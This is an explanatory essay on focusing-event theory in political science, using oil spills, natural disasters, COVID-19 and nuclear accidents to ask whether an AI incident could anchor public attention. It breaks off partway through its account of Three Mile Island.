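# Focusing events and AI risk: why no disaster has anchored public attention, and what would follow one

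## What a focusing event is and how it is supposed to work

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to the same problem at the same time. Political scientists use the term to explain how a problem that experts have discussed for years can reach a government's agenda within days. An agenda here is the set of problems that the public, the news media or a legislature is paying attention to at a given time. The idea also appears in debates about catastrophic AI risk, the risk of very large harm from advanced artificial intelligence through misuse or loss of human control. Some participants expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that reveals the danger of a larger one. Whether an AI incident could have that effect depends on what makes any event focus attention, and whatever political scientists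 know about that comes from studying other kinds of disasters.

The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that many Americans thought of as pristine wilderness. Broadcasters showed oiled birds, sea mammals and beaches in real time. After the spill, environmental groups testified before Congress more often, and in 1990 Congress broke a long deadlock over oil-spill law. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, doubts that the same spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when pictures travelled less easily, or in an industrial harbour, where it would have looked like one more case of pollution among many.

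### Kingdon's account and Birkland's definition

John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He thought that officials seldom notice a problem because of statistics alone and usually need a push from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Kingdon thought that such a symbol reinforced a worry people already had in a vaguer form, and did not start anything by itself.

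Kingdon's list is very loose: a plane crash, a scanner and a senator's sick child have little in common except that each got somebody's attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland replaced the list with a definition made up of five conditions, which a researcher can check against the facts of an event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues quote the definition in full in *During Disaster* (2021) and call the 1997 study the gold standard among scholars of disaster policy.

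The event must be *sudden*. That excludes a problem that builds up in the statistics, such as rising unemployment, however serious it becomes. Experts may well expect events of the kind; what they cannot foresee is the time and place, and elected officials and general reporters do not expect the event at all. Birkland also sets apart events that somebody creates on purpose, such as a protest rally, because the organisers can plan for the advantage it will give them. In an undated conference abstract, *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, he puts these in a different class from what he calls "focal crisis events", meaning accidents and disasters. (A product launch is also a planned act, which makes the release of ChatGPT an awkward case.)

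A focusing event must be *relatively rare*. Birkland suspects that disasters may stop working as focusing events once they become frequent, and he wants researchers to look for large hurricanes or school shootings that drew less response than earlier ones of the same size. But the definition sets no threshold for rarity, and some evidence suggests that repetition can increase attention. All the mentions of aviation accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago that year and two aircraft collided over San Diego in late 1978. Kingdon reasoned that two crashes close together look like a trend, while one can look like a fluke.

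A focusing event must *do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm*. A near miss or a small accident qualifies if it suggests a larger one could happen, so a warning shot could count. Whether an event meets this condition is often open to argument. Birkland writes that an event gains attention when important participants can make a prima facie case that it reveals something bad. That is easy with dead seabirds but much harder with a fault that hurt nobody.

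The harm must be *concentrated*, or potentially so, on a definable place or community of interest, rather than spread thinly over everybody. An air crash kills many people in one spot, while road accidents kill people a few at a time all over a country, so aviation produces more focusing events than driving, although flying is safer. The phrase "community of interest" covers victims who live far apart but belong to a recognisable group, such as the customers of one bank.

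Lastly, policymakers and the public must *learn of the event at virtually the same time*. This excludes problems that officials or companies knew about for months before a newspaper found them. The condition matters because a company that knows first can settle on an explanation, brief its allies and choose when to break the news.

Birkland's 2005 lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, list only three of the five criteria, namely harm, an affected community and near-simultaneous knowledge. The 2019 paper adds rarity back to the list and mentions suddenness in its conclusion. The 1997 wording is the strictest of these and the easiest to apply consistently.

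### From event to policy

The first effect of such an event is news coverage. Editors give prominence to dramatic pictures and sympathetic victims because both meet their usual standards for news. When more people look at a policy, they mostly find fault with it, a point Birkland takes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study how long periods of stable policy end in sudden change. The attention is therefore unwelcome to the policy community, meaning the officials, experts, companies and groups that regularly deal with the problem and had been managing it out of public view.

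Groups then mobilise and fight over how many other people should get involved. Those who want change try to draw in more of the public, which political scientists call issue expansion. Those content with existing policy try to keep the matter small or technical, which is called containment. Both tactics appear in the testimony after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Environmental groups named particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared before committees less often than before the accident, and when they came, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking them to the *Exxon Valdez*.

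Much of this fight is over causal attribution, the public settling of what or who caused the harm. Birkland's slides list three explanations given for the *Exxon Valdez* spill: an act of God, a drunken captain, and government interference. They also note that the restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers for its own crisis, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor. Each explanation suggests what remedy, if any, is needed. If an accident was pure chance, nobody has to change anything. DeLeo and colleagues observe that the people responsible for a problem can therefore shift blame away from human failing by claiming that no one could have foreseen the event.

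Successful expansion puts the problem on an agenda, or on several in turn. Birkland distinguishes the systemic agenda (roughly, what people are discussing as a public issue), the institutional agenda of problems that a legislature or agency has formally taken up, and the decision agenda of matters close to a vote. Each has limited space, so a problem can dominate the news for a month without ever reaching a committee.

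Even a problem that reaches the policy agenda needs more than attention, and Kingdon's wider theory, the Multiple Streams Framework, explains what else it needs. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces the framework to the "garbage can" model of organisations that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon reduced these to three streams: problems, proposals that specialists have already prepared, and politics (the party balance, interest groups and the national mood). A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. In *Institutional crisis and the policy agenda*, Ansell, Boin and Kuipers describe the standard view in these terms, with a crisis opening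 the window and issues passing through it.

A focusing event acts on the problem stream. It cannot produce a bill or change a majority, which is why Kingdon said that such events need to be accompanied by something else. The first large legislative result of the September 11, 2001 attacks, for example, was the USA Patriot Act. Its text was more or less ready when the attacks created an occasion to pass it, and the American right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years.

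Everyone involved knows that the window will soon close, so people with a proposal hurry to attach it to the event, while their opponents try to delay. In 1972, Anthony Downs had described how public attention moves through an issue-attention cycle, in which an "alarmed discovery" gives way to a growing awareness of what a solution would cost. Opponents of change try to delay a decision until discussion turns to that cost. Birkland differs from Downs in thinking that the alarm can leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes.

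The steps also don't form a fixed sequence. Birkland warned his students in 2005 that stages of the policy process may be skipped, come in a different order or never be completed. Attention, policy change and learning, which people often treat as one result, can each occur without the others. Event-related learning means a change in policy that draws on evidence of what the event showed to be wrong. Researchers distinguish instrumental learning, about whether a policy tool works, from social learning, about how to frame the problem and what underlies it. In a comment on Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*, Bryan Jones noted that attention after an event often changes policy, and asked whether governments learn from the event or repeat past errors.

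Disasters differ in how much policy changes afterwards and in whether an inquiry comes before the change. The Columbine school shooting of 1999 drew enormous attention, and Americans argued about guns, video games, music, parenting and neglected teenagers. The change that followed was modest. Congress legislated on tougher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few things it could realistically legislate about. After September 11, policy changed quickly, but the commission on the attacks began more than a year later, when the Patriot Act was already law. A count of new statutes is therefore a poor measure of learning. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters send more money to existing programmes without anybody having examined whether those programmes work.

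### Potential and actual events, and the charge of circularity

Birkland calls an event that meets his conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can know on the day whether it will change an agenda. If it does, it is an actual focusing event. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* states explicitly that many potential focusing events do not change an agenda. Birkland describes his theory as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it accounts for effects only once they have appeared. He looked for effects over the two years after an event, while granting that some fade much sooner and others take much longer.

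The distinction guards against circular reasoning. If a researcher labels something a focusing event because it drew a great deal of attention, the label cannot then explain the attention. No evidence could count against such an explanation either, since any disaster that Congress ignored would drop out of the category. Kingdon's version is open to this objection because he characterised disasters by an effect, their power to "bowl over everything standing in the way" on the agenda. Researchers can avoid the problem by applying Birkland's conditions first, to every event of a given kind, and measuring attention afterwards. An earthquake that led to no hearings then stays in the data as an event that failed to draw attention.

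The definition is still partly circular. The public learns of most events through news coverage, so an accident that editors ignored does not meet the condition of simultaneous knowledge and is left out of the sample, although a fair test needs to include such failures. Whether a harmless accident "reveals" future harm also depends partly on whether somebody persuaded others that it did. Birkland adds that scholars tend to study "domains prone to disaster", so they may be selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because the outcome was already there. A study of AI can guard against these problems by looking hard for incidents that met the conditions and had no effect.

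### Birkland's criticism of his own model

By 2019 Birkland had become dissatisfied with both Kingdon's account and his own. He thought Kingdon's use of "focusing event" was too broad because it included symbols and personal experiences, which have no definite time or place, and because political actors work on symbols constantly. He proposed keeping the term only for sudden, harmful, unexpected events. In the same paper he argued that large events become symbols, as Hurricane Katrina did, and that people then give them whatever meaning suits their goals. The two positions are compatible if the event comes first and the symbol grows out of it, but the second poses a problem for his earlier theory.

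Birkland now called that theory "rather mechanistic". It held, roughly, that an event occurs, bad things happen, policymakers examine the causes, and the debate narrows because everybody can see more clearly what went wrong. The models behind it related the size of the agenda after an event to the event's damage and scope, news coverage, the mobilisation of groups and the tone of the debate. They did not record what people were saying about the event. Birkland concedes in the conference abstract that they also left out whether proposals were ready and whether the politics were favourable. In Kingdon's theory, these conditions decide whether the attention leads to anything.

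He thinks the most important mistake was to assume that more attention means less ambiguity. Ambiguity here means that there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. He tests the assumption against September 11, after which the debate about aviation security widened. The hijackers had carried simple weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. If events narrowed debates, this one should have settled on passenger screening and cockpit doors. Congress did deal with both, but the debate also spread to bomb-detection equipment, checks on airport employees and many other measures, most of which specialists had been discussing for years.

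He therefore proposes a different pattern, as a hypothesis for others to test. An event first widens the range of explanations and remedies, and then the range shrinks as people discover which ideas are unconstitutional, unaffordable or politically hopeless. On this account, advocates of change should put forward as many ideas as they can in the early days, while defenders of existing policy need only wait. Birkland's example of this waiting is the National Rifle Association, which tells the public after a shooting that haste makes bad law and that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy. He adds that a perfectly clear event might make reform harder, since compromise needs some room for people to interpret the same event differently.

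His evidence for this is a handful of American cases he had already studied, which he reexamined with a new question in a conference paper he marked as work in progress. The cases are enough to discredit the idea that a disaster's meaning is self-evident, but they don't establish how often debates widen or how fast they narrow.

### Long crises: the COVID-19 extension

The definition was also hard to apply to events that go on for months. In 2020 many commentators and scholars called COVID-19 a focusing event, and DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, checked whether it was one. They found that it was harmful and relatively rare, but not sudden for American policymakers, since doctors had identified the disease in Wuhan in December 2019 and the United States did not report its first case until January 20. They also found that its harm was global and that health officials knew of it before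 the public did. The last finding is less certain. Chinese officials reported the cluster on December 31 and the *New York Times* had a story by January 6, so the case for a real gap rests mainly on wide coverage coming only in February and March.

COVID-19 took over the agenda even though it failed most of the test for a focusing event. The team counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and in *New York Times* stories over 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They then related those counts to the number of human cases in each outbreak, using a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for count data. For each additional 1.73 million COVID-19 cases, or one standard deviation, they report almost 70 percent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 percent more stories. They took those percentages directly from the coefficients, 0.706 and 3.394.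 With the logarithmic link that such models normally use, coefficients of that size would mean that entries about doubled and stories rose about thirtyfold, so the published figures probably understate the estimate. The pandemic clearly crowded out other diseases, but the precision of the estimate is doubtful in either form because the pandemic occupies only three of the 103 quarters.

Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 in the period. Nearly all paid for relief, testing or care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. The authors found one modest case of instrumental learning, when Congress rewrote the terms of its small-business loans after owners complained. They found nothing designed to prevent another pandemic. They expected broader reform once the disease receded, but wrote too early to check.

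To include such cases, they propose a continuum between events and indicators, which are the statistics that reveal slow problems. Its two dimensions are how fast the cases accumulate and how long the effects last.

- Slow and short: the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, which hardly registered with American policymakers.
- Slow and long: avian influenza, which gave officials time to prepare before any disaster came.
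- Fast and short: SARS in 2003, along with most earthquakes and terrorist attacks. This is the classic focusing event, and attention to it fades quickly.
- Fast and long: COVID-19, where a running count of cases hardened in people's minds into a single event and opened several policy windows in succession.

The scheme has no firm cut-offs, and COVID-19 is the only case in its last group. It does fit Kristin O'Donovan's finding, cited in the same paper, that single disasters tend not to open a policy window but accumulated experience of several does. COVID-19 more firmly establishes that an event can miss several of Birkland's conditions and still dominate public attention, so meeting those conditions is only one route to the agenda.

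### The definition as a checklist

An analyst should judge whether a new incident meets the five conditions using what people could observe at the time. The analyst should record the incident's effects separately, with attention, policy change and learning each on its own line. The verdicts on COVID-19 below come from DeLeo and colleagues, who treat suddenness and rarity as one condition.

| Condition | Question to ask of an incident | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | COVID-19, early 2020 |
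|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Did it happen at a moment that no major actor chose and that non-specialists did not expect? | Yes | No |
| Relatively rare | Is it unusual enough that people do not treat it as routine? | Yes, for its setting and its effects | Yes |
| Harmful or revealing harm | Did it do damage, or show that worse could come, without a long argument? | Yes, and visibly | Yes |
| Concentrated | Can one name the place or the group that suffered or could suffer? | Yes, the Alaskan coast | No, global |
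| Known to all at once | Did the public and policymakers find out at virtually the same time? | Yes | No, officials knew first |

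## Hurricanes, earthquakes and oil spills: what counts of hearings and news show

An earthquake and a hurricane that do the same amount of damage can have very different effects on Congress. Birkland showed this in *After Disaster* by comparing the politics of different hazards. Each hazard has its own policy domain, made up of agencies, experts and interest groups. He found that an event's effect depends heavily on its domain, and less than one would expect on the number of people affected.

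### How Birkland counted attention

Birkland's "political model" predicts the change in the agenda from a disaster's harm and scope, news coverage, mobilisation and the tone of the debate. For Congress, he recorded what witnesses at committee hearings talked about and whether they referred to a specific disaster.

The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, and tone made more difference for earthquakes. Birkland's explanation is that earthquake policy is more political. Events with greater scope, meaning those that affected more people, did not put more pressure on elected officials. A student of democracy might expect them to, but Birkland writes "I find this not to be the case", in a passage Reda quotes in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*.

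The testimony helps explain the difference between the two natural hazards. Witnesses who named a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who named none talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which Congress set up in 1977 to support research on reducing earthquake damage. At hurricane hearings, witnesses talked mainly about relief whether or not they named a particular storm.

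For his later book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland did a similar count of *New York Times* stories about the two hazards from January 1990 to October 2002. He sorted the stories by whether they concerned an actual event and coded their topics. One story could have several topics. The table gives the percentage of stories in each group that dealt with a given topic. It leaves out hurricane stories that did not concern an actual event because there were only 13.

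| Topic | Hurricane stories about an event (363) | Earthquake stories about an event (135) | Earthquake stories with no event (210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 10 | 49 | 6 |
| Relief | 14 | 17 | 1 |
| Recovery | 28 | 29 | 2 |
| Mitigation (reducing damage in advance) | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Science | 4 | 19 | 14 |
| Future threats | no such category | 17 | 14 |

About 97 percent of the hurricane stories were about an actual storm, while only 39 percent of the earthquake stories were about an actual earthquake. Birkland did not create a category for future hurricanes because so few stories discussed them. Relief and recovery took up nearly the same share of event coverage for both hazards, so hurricanes draw attention to relief just as any natural disaster does. Earthquakes are unusual because reporters also ask how to prevent the next disaster, and keep writing about the danger when nothing has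 happened.

These counts show associations, which could have more than one causal explanation. Committees choose their witnesses, so a rise in testimony from scientists may mean that scientists got the subject onto the agenda, or that a chairman who already cared about it invited them. News coverage may prompt hearings, but reporters also cover hearings. Very large disasters are rare in any domain, so one or two can dominate a result. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the disaster. A single New York newspaper is also a limited measure of national attention, particularly to earthquakes, which most Americans associate with California.

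### Deaths, damage and the kind of disaster

Research using much larger datasets finds that deaths matter more, at least for news coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) tracked 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, and found that foreign coverage of a disaster was strongly related to the number of people it killed. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew heavy coverage, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures drew less.

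Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg had earlier estimated such differences for American television news. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2021) cites their estimates that, to get the same coverage as a deadly volcano, a flood had to kill 674 times as many people, a drought 2,395 times as many and a famine 38,920 times as many. Slower disasters needed more deaths to get the same coverage, which is roughly what one would expect from Birkland's condition of suddenness.

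Arnold and colleagues studied only hurricanes. They measured how often English-language tweets, in a 10 percent sample of Twitter, used a hashtag with the name of each of the 75 Atlantic hurricanes between 2009 and 2019. When they modeled a storm's total attention over a year using both its deaths and its damage, all on logarithmic scales, ten times the deaths went with about three times the attention, and ten times the damage with about 1.7 times. But when they added a term for deaths and damage in combination, the separate effect of deaths almost vanished. They interpret this to mean that a storm gets much less attention if it kills many people but destroys relatively little property. They suggest this may be because Twitter users are richer than average and few of them live in poor regions.

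A storm's official category also seemed to matter. Compared with a category 1 hurricane that did the same harm, a category 4 storm drew 5.6 times the attention and a category 5 storm 4.6 times. The category 5 figure comes from only six storms, and its 95 percent interval in the preprint *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) runs from about two-thirds to 37 times, so only category 4 storms clearly drew more attention than category 1 storms. Forecasters announce a category before anyone knows the damage, so people may respond partly to the category itself.

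Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows that deaths can be a poor predictor of attention. It killed over 3,000 people, far more than any other Atlantic hurricane of the decade. At its peak, its hashtag made up about five of every 100,000 words in English tweets, while Hurricane Irma's had reached 46 per 100,000 two weeks earlier. Some of the gap arises because many Puerto Ricans tweet in Spanish and because the storm had cut off 95 percent of the island's mobile phone towers. But Spanish tweets also mentioned Maria less than Irma.

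These findings are compatible with Birkland's. Deaths help get a disaster into the news, and whether Congress then acts depends on who is ready to use the coverage.

### Earthquakes have a lobby for prevention

The lobby for earthquake safety took most of a century to form. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local business boosters played down the danger, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. Boosters tried to deny the danger again after an earthquake in Santa Barbara in 1925. This was harder in 1933, when the Long Beach earthquake damaged the Los Angeles area, and California passed the Field Act to make school buildings safer. Structural engineering then became an established discipline, helped by research on how buildings withstand nuclear blasts. The Alaska earthquake of 1964 led to a very large study by the National Academy of Sciences and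 to the first ideas for a national policy.

By the time of the San Fernando earthquake in 1971, California had experts who knew what they wanted. Birkland links sixteen laws, programmes and studies to particular earthquakes, five of them to San Fernando. Those five cover fault-zone mapping, hospital safety, instruments for recording strong shaking, a state Seismic Safety Commission and the strengthening of bridges. Nationally, supporters of earthquake research included Senator Alan Cranston and Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. They got their federal programme in 1977, six years after San Fernando and thirteen after the Alaska earthquake, so a researcher who looked only at the two years after each earthquake would have missed it.

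California also passed two laws in 1986 that Birkland attributes to the previous year's earthquake in Mexico City, although no building in California had collapsed. An organised group can evidently use a disaster elsewhere, provided it already has a proposal and can argue that the same thing could happen at home.

Birkland compiled the list by starting from laws and naming the event behind each one, so it would leave out any earthquake that changed nothing. The list is therefore evidence that experts used some earthquakes well, but it can't be used to work out what proportion of earthquakes lead to reform.

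### Hurricanes, relief and the case of Katrina

Hurricanes had no comparable lobby. In *After Disaster* Birkland wrote that the domain "contains no discernible advocacy coalition", meaning no lasting alliance of groups and officials pressing for a policy. Politicians therefore did what was easy and popular, which was to hand out federal money after the storm. Congress did not create a wind-hazard programme until 2004, 27 years after the earthquake programme. It copied the earthquake programme's design and passed the measure as part of that programme's renewal.

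Disaster relief appeals to politicians because the people it helps know they were helped and are soon grateful, whereas nobody can identify the houses that would have collapsed without a building code. From 1988 to mid-1996 the federal government spent less than 2 percent as much on the main mitigation grants as on general disaster relief. Yet a 2005 study by the Multihazard Mitigation Council, part of an American building-science institute, estimated that each dollar spent on mitigation produced four dollars in benefits. The best time to build more safely is during reconstruction, but that is when residents and local officials most want to put things back as they were.

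Project Impact shows how a prevention programme without a constituency can be closed with little resistance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started the programme in 1997 to help communities prepare for disasters. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, supporters credited the programme with keeping damage in Seattle small. The Bush administration closed it that year, and only a few members of Congress and local champions fought hard to save it.

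Comparing two hazards cannot show that organised experts explain the difference between them, because Birkland himself lists four other contrasts that occur together. Nobody can predict earthquakes, which makes people dread them more, while hurricane warnings allow people to leave. Large earthquakes cluster in one state, while hurricane damage is more spread out. California has been better at putting lessons into practice. Engineers can strengthen a building against shaking, but protection from hurricanes often requires unpopular limits on where people may build. The expert lobby may itself have grown out of the clustering of earthquakes in a rich state with good universities.

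Hurricane Andrew suggests that a storm can partly make up for the missing lobby if it exposes enough problems. It hit southern Florida in 1992 and revealed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of building codes and insurers who could not bear the losses. Florida changed its codes, set up a catastrophe fund and later began spending $10 million a year on reducing losses. As far as Birkland could tell, no other hurricane had changed state policy as much as the major earthquakes had.

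Hurricane Katrina drew worldwide attention in August 2005. The suffering was much clearer than who was responsible for what went wrong. Defenders of the federal government blamed Louisiana's governor for the kind of declaration she had requested, critics blamed FEMA, and the mayor of New Orleans had failed to carry out the city's emergency plan. The Bush administration argued that a storm of this size might have overwhelmed anyone.

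In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland traces much of the failure in Hurricane Katrina to the previous focusing event, the September 11 attacks. Congress responded to the attacks by moving FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and taking away its preparedness work, although in his view they had revealed no great fault in emergency management. FEMA shifted its attention from natural hazards to terrorism, and from mitigation to response. Congress returned the lost functions in the Post-Katrina Reform Act of 2006, which fairly directly corrected an error the storm had exposed. On the Gulf Coast, developers in Biloxi replaced damaged homes with casinos and apartment towers. The new buildings were somewhat stronger, but they put more people in the path of the next hurricane.

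A little over three years after the storm, Birkland judged that the window for major change had closed because the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had taken over the national agenda. He strongly supports mitigation, and his judgment was an informed opinion rather than the result of a count. Congress did pay for a large new system of levees and floodwalls around New Orleans, which many people would call prevention. Birkland has long been sceptical of such works because they can give residents a false sense of security.

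Money may also be an obstacle. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models how climate disasters affect policies to cut emissions. In the model, a disaster makes voters value such policies more, but it also destroys output and leaves the government with a bill for reconstruction. The government is then less able to pay for the policies, so the disaster can slow them down. A revised version, *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (2026), adds that voters overweight a recent disaster when judging future risk. The argument is theoretical and concerns emissions rather than building codes, but the budget problem would apply to any expensive prevention.

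### Three oil spills

The politics of oil spills differ from those of hurricanes and earthquakes because people cause spills, and other people are already angry with the industry. Environmental groups want stricter rules, oil and shipping companies want to limit their costs, and the damage is easy to photograph.

In January 1969 a well blew out under a Union Oil platform off Santa Barbara, California, and several million gallons of crude oil escaped, much of it onto beaches. Within fifteen months the United States had the National Environmental Policy Act, which made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions, and a water-quality law that made polluters liable for cleaning up oil. People often credit the spill with helping to pass both, but it is hard to say how much it added, because the environmental movement was already growing quickly and legislators had been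 worrying about oil since the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a better test because Congress was considering much the same proposals before and after it. Since 1975 the House and Senate had failed to agree on a law to settle who pays for a spill, and much of the argument was about whether federal law should override stricter state laws. The tanker spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil in 1989, and Birkland credits public outrage with ending the fourteen-year deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, seventeen months after the accident. It raised the limits on what shipowners could be made to pay, created a clean-up fund, phased in double hulls for tankers and left the state laws in place.

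Before the accident, most voters had no reason to follow a dispute about tanker liability, so the companies and the politicians who took their side could delay legislation with little political risk. The spill increased that risk. Committees had been working on bills for years, so the spill did not have to prompt a new one. The timing is good evidence that the accident mattered, though several smaller spills in American waters followed before the final vote and must have helped.

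The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers, and the well leaked for almost three months. The government estimated that it released about 4.9 million barrels of oil, nearly twenty times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. Yet Congress did much less than it had after the *Exxon Valdez*. The House passed a bill on drilling safety and liability that July, but the Senate never voted on it. The main statute, passed in 2012, directed most of the civil penalties to the Gulf states, which made its effect closer to that of hurricane relief than to that of the 1990 Act.

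A lack of attention cannot explain this. Pew Research Center's *100 Days of Gushing Oil* counted about 2,866 stories between April 20 and July 28, 2010. The spill filled 22 percent of the space or airtime for news in the outlets studied, and the economy came second with 12 percent. In many of Pew's surveys, between 50 and 60 percent of Americans said they were following the story "very closely", a larger share than at the most critical moments of that year's fight over health care.

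In 2010, Congress had no bill like the one it had in 1989, which had long been debated and was stuck on a few known points. The 1990 Act already established who should pay for a spill, even if its limits were out of date. The White House also got BP, which was in charge of the well, to create a $20 billion fund for Gulf residents without any new law. People also had a company to blame. BP's role took up 27 percent of the news coverage from May 10 onwards and the government's role 17 percent, and Pew found that BP and its chief executive, Tony Hayward, came across as the villains. Someone who thinks that one careless company caused a disaster has less reason to demand new rules for the whole industry. These explanations are plausible, but Exxon also made a good villain in 1989, so the difference between the two cases lies in the bills available and not in blame alone.

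### How quickly attention falls by half

Pew calls most disasters "one-week wonders". If attention falls at a constant rate, any two of Pew's weekly figures are enough to estimate roughly how long it takes to halve.

| Disaster | Peak share of American news | Later share | Days to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech shooting, 2007 | 51% | 7% one week later | 2.4 |
| Minneapolis bridge collapse, 2007 | 25% | about 6% one week later | 3.5 |
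| West Virginia mine accident, 2010 | 17% | 3% one week later | 2.8 |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 41% | 3% by the sixth week | 9.3 |

Weekly averages are too coarse for the decimals to mean much, but attention to the three American disasters clearly halved within a week. Even after the Haiti earthquake, which killed about a quarter of a million people, attention lasted only a little longer.

Deepwater Horizon's share of news coverage, by contrast, was still climbing five weeks after the explosion, when it reached 38 percent, according to Benton Institute's *Oil Spill Coverage Engulfs the Media*. RBR's *Gulf oil spill dominates news coverage again* (2010) reports that it slipped to 35 percent the next week, and according to Benton Institute's *Press Coverage and Public Interest*, it peaked above 40 percent. Pew gives an average of 38 percent for the four weeks from May 24 to June 20, so the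 peak must have come in one of the last two, seven weeks or more after the explosion. Pew says coverage stayed high because the breaking news never stopped. Oil kept flowing, engineers kept trying to cap the well, and each new estimate of the leak was worse than the one before.

For hurricanes there is a proper model of decay. In their 2020 preprint, Arnold and colleagues fitted a curve in which attention comes from two groups. People in the first group either lose interest, at rate *p*, or move into the second group, at rate *r*. The second group loses interest at a rate *q*. If attention starts at *N*, its level after *t* days is

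S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

The first term usually decays quickly, halving every ln 2/(p + r) days, while the second halves every ln 2/q days. Fifty of the 75 storms drew enough attention for a fit. The fast half-life averaged 1.3 days for hashtags, and the median slow half-life was about 24 days. The fit was poor for a few storms because attention returned months later, for example when politicians argued over the size of a recovery package.

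Arnold and colleagues guess that the first group consists largely of people the storm affected, and the second of reporters, charity workers and others with a professional interest, but they did not check who wrote the tweets. If they are right, public attention to a hurricane mostly disappears within days, while the policy community keeps discussing it.

News coverage has a long tail of the same kind. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, describes a study in which 62.8 percent of disaster coverage came in the first 30 days. At a constant rate of decline, this would mean a half-life of about three weeks. National outlets covered disasters for an average of 178 days excluding Katrina, and about a year including it. On Twitter, Hurricane Maria's hashtag took 175 days to collect 90 percent of its first year's attention, against 15 days for Hurricane Harvey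 and one to four days for a typical storm. The crisis in Puerto Rico went on for months, and attention continued with it at a low level.

The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill. That is more than twenty half-lives of public attention at the slow rate for hurricanes. Attention to oil spills may well fade more slowly, but at any plausible rate few people would still have been thinking about tanker liability by then, so somebody had to keep working on the bill after most of the public had lost interest.

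### Narrative numbing

These decay rates each describe a single disaster. If people have lived through a long run of crises, the next one may attract less attention from the start. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study published in 2026, tests this idea on eighteen hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses Google searches over a year to measure public interest in each storm. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic than before it, and it was still lower afterwards.

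They attribute this to political polarisation and to the flood of information and misinformation that came with COVID-19, which they say have weakened both the events themselves and the stories advocates tell about them. When an advocate says that a hurricane proves the need for better building codes, the audience has already heard many such claims, often contradictory ones.

The result fits Birkland's suspicion that disasters lose their power when they become common, but eighteen storms is a small sample. Attention to hurricanes varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on where they land and what they destroy, so two sets of six can easily differ for reasons unrelated to the public's state of mind. Competition for attention would also produce the drop seen during the pandemic. The continued low interest afterwards is harder to explain that way, though people may also have changed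 how they look for news about storms. A stronger test would match storms by strength, landfall and damage, and compare searches about hurricanes with searches about unrelated subjects over the same years.

Over shorter periods, one disaster can make people more alert to the next. In 2017 Twitter users began talking about Irma long before it made landfall, and Arnold and colleagues think Harvey's devastation a few days earlier had primed them. Maria came two weeks after Irma and got a fraction of the attention. Fatigue may have played a part, but Maria also struck an island that English-speaking Americans hear little about, and the 2017 data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

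## Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima: case histories

Nuclear accidents were the fourth hazard in Birkland's *After Disaster*. Only three severe ones have happened at power stations. That is too few to study by counting, as researchers can with hurricanes, so most knowledge of their politics comes from case histories. The first of the three, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, did almost no measurable harm to health.

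### Three Mile Island: five days of alarm

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped working. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the pipes around the reactor, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it was closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, describes what followed in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. No instrument showed whether water covered the core, so the operators went by the water level in a connected tank. Because the tank seemed to be getting too full, they cut back the emergency cooling water while coolant was escaping through the stuck valve. The core overheated and part of it melted.

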